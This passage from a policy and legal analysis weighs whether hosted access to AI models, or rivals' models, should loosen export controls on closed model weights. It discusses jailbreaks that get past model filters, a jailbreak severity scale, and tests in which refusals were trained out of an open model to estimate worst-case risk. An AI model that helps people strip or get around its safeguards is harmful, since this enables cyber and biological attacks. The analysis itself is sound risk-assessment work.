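Commerce could reply that the fourth step leaves out half the definition of "published", because the public must also be free to pass the technology on. A release doesn't require that freedom. If a U.S. engineering firm shows controlled drawings to a hundred foreign clients who have all signed confidentiality agreements, it has released the drawings a hundred times without publishing them. Commerce can therefore say without contradiction that access is a release but not a publication.

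This reply works well for the drawings, because each client learns something that only the promise stops them from repeating. Fable's users, however, cannot pass the model on because they never received it. If Commerce relied on that fact to show that Fable was unpublished, it would undermine its own claim that Anthropic had released the model to its users.

Even after a year of using Fable, a user could not tell a colleague what its weights are. This makes hosted use different from inspecting a machine, an example Commerce might use to argue that a release does not require a copy. A visitor who studies a machine closely enough can learn how it works without taking anything away, and can then explain it to a colleague.

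The symmetry argument is therefore a good objection to the June order but a bad argument for exempting a file of weights from control. Anyone who finds it absurd that three days of open sign-up could have published Fable's secret weights has a reason to reject the first step, and with it the claim that using the model exports it. For Heron's developer, the answer to question A remains no either way. If use is not a release, the API has given nobody the model, and if it is, the customers still cannot pass the model on.

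Teal's developer has more to gain. If using a model does not export it, the current EAR do not require a licence to serve an ordinary foreign customer, whether or not Heron already offers the same capability. Answers containing controlled technology and customers in sanctioned countries would still be a problem. The developer would need to compare Teal with Heron only if Congress or BIS extended the controls to remote use.

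## Comparison with what others have made available

Plover's developer argues that it should be free to export Plover's weights because foreigners can already get the same capability. US export law has allowed two versions of this argument. Under a procedure called foreign availability, the Commerce Department can lift a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item. The January 2025 rule on model weights exempted some closed weights if the public could download a model at least as good. Neither would have helped Plover's developer much, because its evidence is Heron, an American model that the public can use but not download.

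### The foreign availability procedure

The procedure is in Part 768 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. Foreign availability exists for a particular country if an alternative to the controlled item meets four criteria:

- its source is outside the United States;
- it is available in fact, because someone makes it in that country or the country can get it from another one;
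- there is enough of it to make the US control ineffective;
- its quality is comparable.

For some countries, including China and Russia, "enough" means enough to meet the country's military needs. Part 768's own list of these countries is badly out of date. It still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

Anyone can ask BIS at any time to lift a control on these grounds. A company refused a licence has 90 days to ask for permission to make that one sale. The applicant sends evidence such as foreign catalogues, sales receipts or a laboratory's comparison of the two products. If BIS thinks foreign availability may exist, it announces an assessment and consults the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Secretary then has four months to decide.

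If the Secretary agrees with the applicant, the control ends or the sale goes ahead, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse or the President overrides the decision on national security grounds. An override lasts six months and can be extended by up to a year while the government tries to persuade the supplier's country to cut off the supply. If the talks fail, BIS has to lift the control.

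In July 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher used an earlier version of the procedure to lift restrictions on sales of IBM AT-class desktop computers to the Soviet bloc, because manufacturers in other countries were making comparable machines. American and foreign suppliers were both selling computers that the buyer would keep, so the comparison was between products of the same kind.

The Part 768 procedure would not have applied to the January 2025 control on weights, because it covers only controls imposed for national security and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed the weights under "regional stability" and anti-terrorism. There is also little sign that companies use the procedure. In an undated notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, BIS expected two respondents, each spending 255 hours on the paperwork.

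### Four alternatives to Plover

Suppose BIS did control Plover's weights for national security, and the firm that wants to buy them is in China. Plover's developer could point to four other ways for the firm to get a model that breaks into 60 of the 100 test systems.

| | Downloadable Chinese weights | Chinese hosted model | US hosted model closed to China | Same US model through a foreign reseller |
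|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the source outside the US? | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not, since the US provider still runs the model |
| Can buyers in China get it? | Yes | Yes, but only as a service | Not officially | Yes, as a service, until the provider closes the accounts |
| Is there enough of it? | Yes | If the provider has enough chips | No | Doubtful |
| Is it as good as a copy of Plover? | Yes, at the same score | Depends on the purpose of the control | Probably not | Probably not |

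Downloadable Chinese weights make the best case for availability. BIS would normally assess quantity by looking at factory output and stocks, but quantity is hardly an issue here because one download can supply every firm in the country. A firm would need chips to run the model, but it would also need them to run Plover.

The developer could still lose on a technicality, because a comparable item must have the characteristics the Commerce Control List gives for the controlled one. If the list described Plover by the computation used to train it, a Chinese model that reached the same score with far less might not count. BIS also asks how far the foreign item relies on US technology, which could matter for a model trained on American chips.

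A Chinese hosted model is harder to classify. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI models, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Part 768 compares items, which it defines as commodities, software or technology, and access to a service is not obviously any of these. The weights behind the service might be an item. Under a literal reading of Part 768, those weights are available to China because a Chinese company produced them there, even if it has the only copy.

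This reading makes some sense because the criterion concerns what a country has, and the Chinese government could probably get the weights from a Chinese company if its army needed them. If Plover's buyer were in Brazil, the same weights would not count as available, because nobody in Brazil could get a copy.

**The US hosted model**, Heron, does not qualify under this procedure because its source is American, and would not qualify even if it accepted Chinese customers. Plover's developer therefore cannot rely on it, and neither could Teal's developer if the control covered hosted access. The rationale is that the government can restrict an American supplier too, so the existence of one does not make a US control futile. This reasoning holds for goods, but the dispute over Fable 5 showed that the government's power over hosted access is doubtful.

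The reseller is literally a person outside the United States, and its customers in China do get the model's answers. But it has no weights to sell, and the American provider can cut it off. BIS's examples of useful evidence include a statement from a company official that the company can legally sell the item, and a report that a foreign manufacturer has no financial or administrative links to a US company. Someone reselling access against the provider's terms would struggle to produce either. A thriving resale trade would show that Chinese users can get around the provider's ban, which is relevant to whether restricting Teal would achieve anything, but it would not show that China has a foreign source of the model.

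### Buyers who want to change the model or use it unobserved

BIS judges comparable quality by an item's function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, and by "any other attribute relevant to the purpose" of the control. Two models with the same score can therefore differ in quality if they differ in something the control was meant to prevent.

In January 2025, BIS said it wanted to control weights in particular because someone who has them can remove a model's safeguards more easily, and because a terrorist group that obtained them might have the model's full abilities permanently. If those are the reasons for the control, a hosted model is not comparable to a copy of the weights, however well it scores on benchmarks.

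Suppose Plover's buyer wants to secretly train the model on the control software of a particular waterworks. A provider that sells fine-tuning could do the training, but it would see the examples. With equally capable downloadable weights, the buyer could do everything it had planned to do with Plover.

Whether a hosted model is a good substitute also depends on who can see its users' requests. A unit of the Chinese army might not mind Alibaba seeing its requests, but a criminal gang probably would. A Chinese hosted model could therefore be a good substitute for Plover if the control is aimed at the army, but a poor one if it is aimed at criminals. Part 768 is mainly about countries and their armed forces, so it gives little guidance on criminals.

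Regulators also need to compare the right versions of the models. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was well behind the best American ones:

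- In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best US models.
- In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choice on the target. The best US models did so in 20 tasks on average.

The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards that the public versions of the US models have. This makes the test the right comparison for a decision about weights, because someone with a copy of the weights can leave those safeguards out. On these results, Kimi K3 was not comparable to the weights of the best US models.

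For a decision about hosted access, the comparison should use US models with their safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Fable 5 with its filters on made no progress on hacking tasks in Anthropic's own tests. The results are not directly comparable because the tests differed, but an attacker might well get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. The Chinese model could therefore be a good reason not to restrict a US model's filtered service without being a good reason to release that model's weights.

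### The moving threshold in the January 2025 rule

The January 2025 rule included its own comparison, which nobody had to apply for. Its control list entry, 4E091, covered closed weights trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Note 2 to the entry exempted a closed model's weights if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. BIS would measure how advanced a model was by combining its results on widely used benchmarks (standard tests of AI models).

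Unlike foreign availability, this exemption did not require a foreign source, so an American open-weight model could make an American closed one exempt. The exporter could use official guidance to decide for itself whether its model qualified, or ask BIS.

Suppose the most advanced published model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and nobody has published a way to match it with fewer. A company whose closed model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train can then export that model's weights without a licence under this entry, because it took fewer operations than the published model.

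Suppose the developer of the larger model offers it only through an API, and matching the best model anyone can download would take 10²⁵ operations. The larger model is well above that figure and above the basic threshold of 10²⁶, so its developer needs a licence no matter how many people use the model through the API.

The assumption about more efficient methods matters because the exemption depended on how much computation was needed to match the published model, regardless of how much its developer had used. If a published method could have matched it with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the closed model at 3 × 10²⁶ would have stayed under export control. BIS said that the figure should not fall as methods improved, so that exporters could rely on it. But the figure would still be low if the published model had needed little computation to begin with.

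This would have made the exemption much narrower than it looked. Epoch AI's data include two models with almost the same overall capability score. Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2, and xAI's closed model Grok 4 scores 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, which it calls speculative, is 5.0 × 10²⁶:

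5.0 × 10²⁶ ÷ 5.8 × 10²⁴ ≈ 86

If Moonshot's methods count as published, matching Kimi K2.5 takes no more than about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is far below 10²⁶, so Kimi K2.5 would not have exempted any closed model that the entry covered. xAI would have needed a licence to export Grok 4's weights even though anyone could download a model about as good.

xAI would have had a reasonable case under BIS's own description of the exemption, which was for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". BIS wanted to compare capabilities but wrote the exemption in terms of computation, which it considered a reasonable proxy. That proxy fails when one developer trains far more efficiently than another. BIS had said it would consider better measures as they became available.

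### Models built from other models

Entry 4E091 also dealt with companies that start from somebody else's open weights, train them further and keep the result secret. The new weights are unpublished, but Note 1 exempted them if the extra training was small enough. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the figure from Note 2, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation of the rule gave the first number as 2 × 10²⁵.)

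For example, suppose the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that this is also the Note 2 figure. A quarter of it is 2.25 × 10²⁵, so the higher limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ applies. A company that adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. That is over the basic threshold, but the company can export the weights without a licence because its own contribution is within the limit. If it adds 3 × 10²⁵, it needs a licence.

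BIS wanted people to be able to adapt open models for useful purposes, so the provision exempted non-public weights adapted from public ones. This was more generous than the encryption rules, under which a product does not become publicly available just because it contains public source code. The exemption could be risky if a little extra training added a dangerous skill, since the limit on that training was based on computation and not on what the model had learned.

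The rule treated training on another model's answers more strictly. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the exporter had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train that model too.

Suppose Heron took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A company spends 4 × 10²⁵ operations training a new model, a quarter of them on answers it bought through Heron's API and never published. For the purposes of the rule, the new model has used at least:

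4 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁶ = 2.4 × 10²⁶

The company needed a licence to export it, unless an exemption applied. If the answers had come from an open-weight model, the company would not have had to count that model's training, and the total would probably have stayed below 10²⁶. The rule therefore treated hosted access and published weights differently here too, which put companies that built on hosted models at a disadvantage.

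### What happened to the rule

Exporters never had to comply with the control on weights. They were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced its plan to rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce it.

Despite that title, the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make their own decisions about the risk of ignoring it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster confirms that the November 2026 rule on chips removed entry 4E091, and BIS's summary of that rule does not mention any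 new control on weights. The moving threshold therefore ended without being used to decide a real case.

### How far open weights are behind

If a future rule made a similar comparison, its effect would depend on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The latest overall estimate of the lag is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

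These figures depend partly on the day they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. An average over a longer period avoids this problem. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind since January. It had earlier put the average at three months, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

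In May 2026, CAISI (2026) gave a government estimate twice as long, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading US models. The gap was only about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI had fixed its own tests in advance and included some that were not public.

CAISI treated the models like students taking an exam. It gave each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and chose the scores that best fitted the results. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

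p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's published scale, each extra 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

The gap varied a lot between tests. On a well-known set of science questions, GPT-5.5 got 96 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they got 78 and 44 per cent. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It added that private tests might overstate the gap because testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models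 badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's weights itself on rented chips and checking that it could reproduce one of the company's results.

The 2025 rule relied on "widely used benchmarks", which are mostly public. These benchmarks would probably have made open models look closer to the frontier than they were, and so lifted controls on closed weights too early.

For a rule about hacking, figures for hacking itself are more useful than the general ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, and catching up. Barry's later estimate for Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of that range. It lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

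The lag between a hosted model and the first open-weight model to match it is roughly how much earlier a control on closed weights would end if the regulator counted hosted models as well as published ones. Fable 5.1 came out on about 1 September 2026, and the first open-weight model to match it followed on 4 November. A rival company with closed weights at that level could have exported them from September if hosted models counted, but would have had to wait another 64 days if only published weights did. For weights that are dangerous because of their hacking capabilities, the wait would be closer to half a year.

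If hosted models counted in the comparison, the launch of each one would also immediately exempt the weights of every closed model no stronger than it. The control would then apply only to models stronger than anything the public could use, such as Mythos 5. A company could exempt its own model's weights by opening an API to the public.

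## Other models can already do it

On the evening the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what had alarmed the government. This argument differs from a claim of foreign availability because it counts American models too and needs no official finding. It concerns *added risk* (or marginal risk), which is how much more harm people could do with a model than without it. Plover's developer makes the same argument when it says that another model with Heron's ability changes nothing.

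### Choosing a baseline

To measure added risk, an assessor has to choose a baseline, which is the set of tools users are assumed to have already. The assessor then compares what people can do with those tools alone to what they could do with the new model as well.

Suppose a criminal gang wants to attack waterworks. With a copy of Plover's weights, it could break into 60 of the 100 test systems. The table shows how much of that counts as added risk under four baselines, each including the ones above it.

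| What the gang already has | Systems it can break into | What Plover's weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Its own skills and ordinary hacking tools | 5 | 55 |
| Heron, with its filters on | 15 | 45 |
| The best downloadable model | 35 | 25 |
| Heron, with its filters off | 60 | 0 |

Plover is equally capable in every row. Its developer relies on the last row, which overstates what is already available, because customers can use Heron without its filters only if they find a way around them. The first row understates what is available because it leaves out a model that the gang could download tonight.

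The baseline also depends on who the users are. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers without models like Mythos can already find many of the bugs those models find. An expert team might break into 50 of the systems unaided, in which case Plover would add at most 10.

### The June 2026 comparison

In the report that led to the June order, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In its first reply, Anthropic named only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a model that could match this.

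Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June. Many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8;
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5;
- Kimi K2.7.

Kimi K2.7 is the only open-weight model on the list, and it was very new. Krikorian writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that its coding version came out the week of the order.

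This is the right kind of comparison for question C, which is whether one hosted service is a reason to leave another uncontrolled. A foreign customer who lost Fable 5 could have got the same results from GPT-5.5. If Amazon's findings were the whole reason for the order, the order protected very little. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites in support a letter in which more than 80 security leaders made a similar point.

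The evidence is still fairly thin. Anthropic was defending its own product, and it did not say how many attempts each model needed. It also tested only what the Amazon researchers had obtained. Even Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, could reproduce the demonstration, so the task was too easy to show how Fable 5 differed from the other models. Another way around the filters might have produced something that GPT-5.5 could not match. Against that possibility, Anthropic cited the thousands of hours that testers had spent attacking the filters without finding a general bypass.

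The comparison is much weaker evidence on question B, which is whether a capability's availability through APIs is a reason to release weights that have it, because it covered only a few results from a filtered service. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". By the company's own account, a copy of the weights would give an attacker far more than any model on the list. Anthropic can consistently say that the reported bypass added nothing and that releasing the weights would add a great deal.

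Krikorian also cites a test closer to the models' full abilities. Britain's AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, in three. The difference is small for ten attempts, but Krikorian accepts that the test does not prove that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos. Both models had closed weights, so the result is not evidence of what people could download.

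### A severity scale with a moving baseline

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and officials had no agreed way to say how serious a *jailbreak* is. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.) In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

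- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but it cannot be lower.

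If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The other axes measure how widely and quickly attackers could use whatever they gained, which doesn't matter if they gained nothing. Without this rule, a well-known trick that worked on any target on the first attempt would get a high total score even if it only made the model repeat what a free scanner reports.

Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw at different times. The jailbreak gets a serious rating in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output today scores zero for capability gain and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

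The first axis therefore tests whether a capability is already available, and assessors have to repeat the test as other tools improve. Its baseline includes scanners, public hacking tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Anthropic's earlier outline explicitly included other, weaker AI models, so hosted models evidently count. Counting them makes sense for a jailbreak of a hosted model, since the provider can tighten its filters if the baseline changes or the score turns out to be wrong.

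It would make less sense for a release of weights. Someone with a copy of Plover does not need a jailbreak to avoid filters on a server, and if the developer posts the weights online, anyone can find them. The score would then depend almost entirely on capability gain. If a regulator counted Heron with its filters off as an existing tool, the gain would be zero, and the scoring would stop before anyone considered that the release was permanent.

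Anthropic itself does not use other models' abilities as the baseline for every task. Fable 5's filters are meant to stop it from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. Anthropic regards finding the rest as low-risk, because defenders need to find flaws to fix them. But the filters are also meant to stop Fable from writing exploits automatically, even exploits that other models could write.

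Whoever chooses the baseline strongly influences the score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave complains that AI companies dispute the severity of what outside testers report and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A company that also chose the baseline could often find a tool that made its own problem look minor. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system that also grades capability gain. The Forum is an association of AI developers, so its involvement makes the choice of baseline less dependent on one company but not independent of the industry.

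### NTIA's three conditions

Assessments for releasing weights have had to deal with permanence from the start. An executive order of 2023 required the US government to report on the risks and benefits of widely available weights, and NTIA did so in July 2024. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
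2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights that people can already download.

Many of the companies and organisations that commented on the plan supported this approach. GitHub, for example, wanted the baseline to include closed models and dangerous information in books and on the internet.

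The first condition puts hosted models in the baseline, which seems to help Plover's developer, but it removes only the risks that open and closed models pose equally. An attack on a waterworks counts against Plover if Heron's filters would have blocked it, but not if the gang could have carried it out just as well through Heron. Loss of control over the model is the kind of difference that NTIA was trying to measure.

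In the table above, Plover's weights add 45 systems to the gang's total with Heron's filters on. The increase falls to 25 under the third condition, because the gang could also download another model. Neither condition justifies the zero in the last row.

NTIA also warned that its approach "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" whenever equally unsafe systems exist. Policymakers could use added risk to judge whether open weights deserved stricter treatment than the alternatives, but the alternatives might themselves be too dangerous.

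NTIA had too little evidence to apply its conditions with much confidence. Most research was on models that developers had already released, so it gave a baseline but could not measure what a future release would add. Evidence good enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the weights had been released. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not require restrictions on them. That recommendation was based on the evidence in 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now.

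### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer can get some of the missing evidence before release by attacking its own model. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it was about to publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

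They imagined an attacker who had technical experts and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. First, they trained gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its other abilities did not suffer. Then they trained it further in each field. For biology, they used specialist data and taught the model to make better use of a web browser. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 exercises from security competitions.

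They compared the results with two groups of models:

- Open-weight models from three Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.
- OpenAI's own closed-weight model o3. For biology, they used a version that did not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what someone could get out of o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. For hacking, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7 per cent of the time.

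In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss scored better than o3. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. On professional-level competition exercises, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

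They concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

The two groups of models served different purposes in this argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets a "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 was presumably below it too. This comparison was about how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms, and it would have been equally sound if OpenAI had never sold access to o3. The comparison with open-weight models showed how much the release would add to what people could already download. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss also treats these as separate questions.

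OpenAI was also already offering a more dangerous hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, which it had released a few weeks earlier and treated as High in biology. If availability through a service were enough to justify releasing weights, OpenAI could have pointed to ChatGPT Agent and skipped most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues instead said that ChatGPT Agent's rating made those tests especially important.

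OpenAI's comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. The unrestricted version of o3 was a fair measure of absolute danger, but using it as a baseline understated the added risk because ordinary customers did not have access to it.

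METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so its rating seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, which tests finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance but did not share them. Outsiders could therefore check that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but not that o3 was safe enough to use as the standard for comparison.

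### What developers may do when a rival is less careful

The *Preparedness Framework* is one of several such policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), these policies set capability thresholds and require developers to test whether a model has reached them and to add safeguards if it has. Some also let the developer relax those safeguards because of what a rival has done.

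OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the other developer has done so and conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

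Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar provision. If another developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would be adding little to the risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, a model reached the most serious risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had listed. If an attacker could cause the same catastrophe with another model, Meta's model would arguably not meet that condition.

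A hosted rival could count under OpenAI's and Anthropic's provisions, since neither required it to publish weights. Both provisions depended on whether the rival had comparable safeguards. Heron might give OpenAI a reason to relax something if it had no filters, but not if it had good filters and monitoring. A powerful open-weight model would be an easier case, because users can leave out or remove most safeguards. Meta's wording is less clear, because the word "uniquely" does not establish whether a filtered service counts as another way to cause the catastrophe.

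These are public promises that companies can rewrite. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since published or updated fuller frameworks, but says the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Without such thresholds and audits, outsiders would find it hard to check a company's claim that a rival had already made its safeguards pointless.

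### Filtered services as a baseline for weights

If Heron's filters stop most attacks, Heron is a poor baseline for Plover's weights, because the weights come without those filters. As UK AISI notes, the developer also cannot withdraw the weights after releasing them.

Plover's developer can reply that Heron gives the public more than Heron's developer intends, because attackers get around its filters and may also split a job into innocent-looking pieces. This is true, but it only supports counting what attackers actually get from Heron. If they manage 15 of the 100 systems, the baseline is 15, and it would be 60 only if the filters were worthless.

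Some models' filters are easy to bypass. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits by itself, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got round its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

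GLM-5.3 gives Plover's developer a much better argument than Heron does, because a buyer could download GLM-5.3, remove any remaining safeguards and use it unobserved. The comparison would then depend on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's scores from August 2026. On a test of finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On a test of exploiting them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Releasing weights as capable as those of Mythos 5 would therefore have added little to people's ability to find vulnerabilities with a downloaded model, but quite a lot to their ability to exploit them.

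### Each release raises the baseline

Suppose a regulator lets a developer publish a model's weights only if the model can break into fewer than five more of the 100 waterworks than the best downloadable model can. The best downloadable model can break into 35 and Plover can break into 60, so the regulator refuses to let Plover's developer publish its weights. Another company then releases a model that can break into 39. The next release can break into 43, and so on. After seven releases that each add four waterworks, anyone can download a model that can break into 63, and the regulator has no reason left to refuse Plover's release.

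Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own method. They recommend also considering absolute risk, in case a series of open-weight releases gradually reaches dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements".

One reply is that the baseline rises whether or not the regulator accepts it. If the seven models come from companies in other countries, refusing to count them will not remove them from anyone's computer. This reply works for a regulator deciding whether a licence for Plover would still achieve anything, but not for one who could have stopped some of the seven. An absolute limit, such as refusing any release that can break into more than 50, would at least have stopped the later models within the regulator's power, though it would also block some releases that add very little.

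Counting hosted models makes the problem worse, because a service may raise the baseline only temporarily. If the provider later improved its filters or closed the service, the baseline would fall, but any weights released because of the higher baseline would remain public.

The baseline can also rise slowly enough for a restriction to be useful. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities arrived about five months later, according to Fasano and colleagues. In the meantime, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fixing them was harder. By late May, Krikorian reports, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs to open-source projects, which had fixed 97. For software still unpatched, it mattered a good deal whether other models could already find the flaws or would not be able to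 until September.

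## Whether access can be turned into a comparable model

Heron's customers can't download its weights, but they can save its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Plover's developer could argue that if enough people can use Heron, somebody will eventually train a similar model and publish it, so a control on Plover's weights only delays public access to a comparable model. The Commerce Department could use the same fact to argue that letting foreigners use a model is equivalent to giving it to them. Both arguments depend on how much of a model someone can reproduce from its answers.

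### From answers to a new model

A developer that wants to distil a hosted model (the teacher) writes prompts that call for the skills it wants, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model (the student) on the rest. For each answer, the training adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity smaller:

−[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + log q(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

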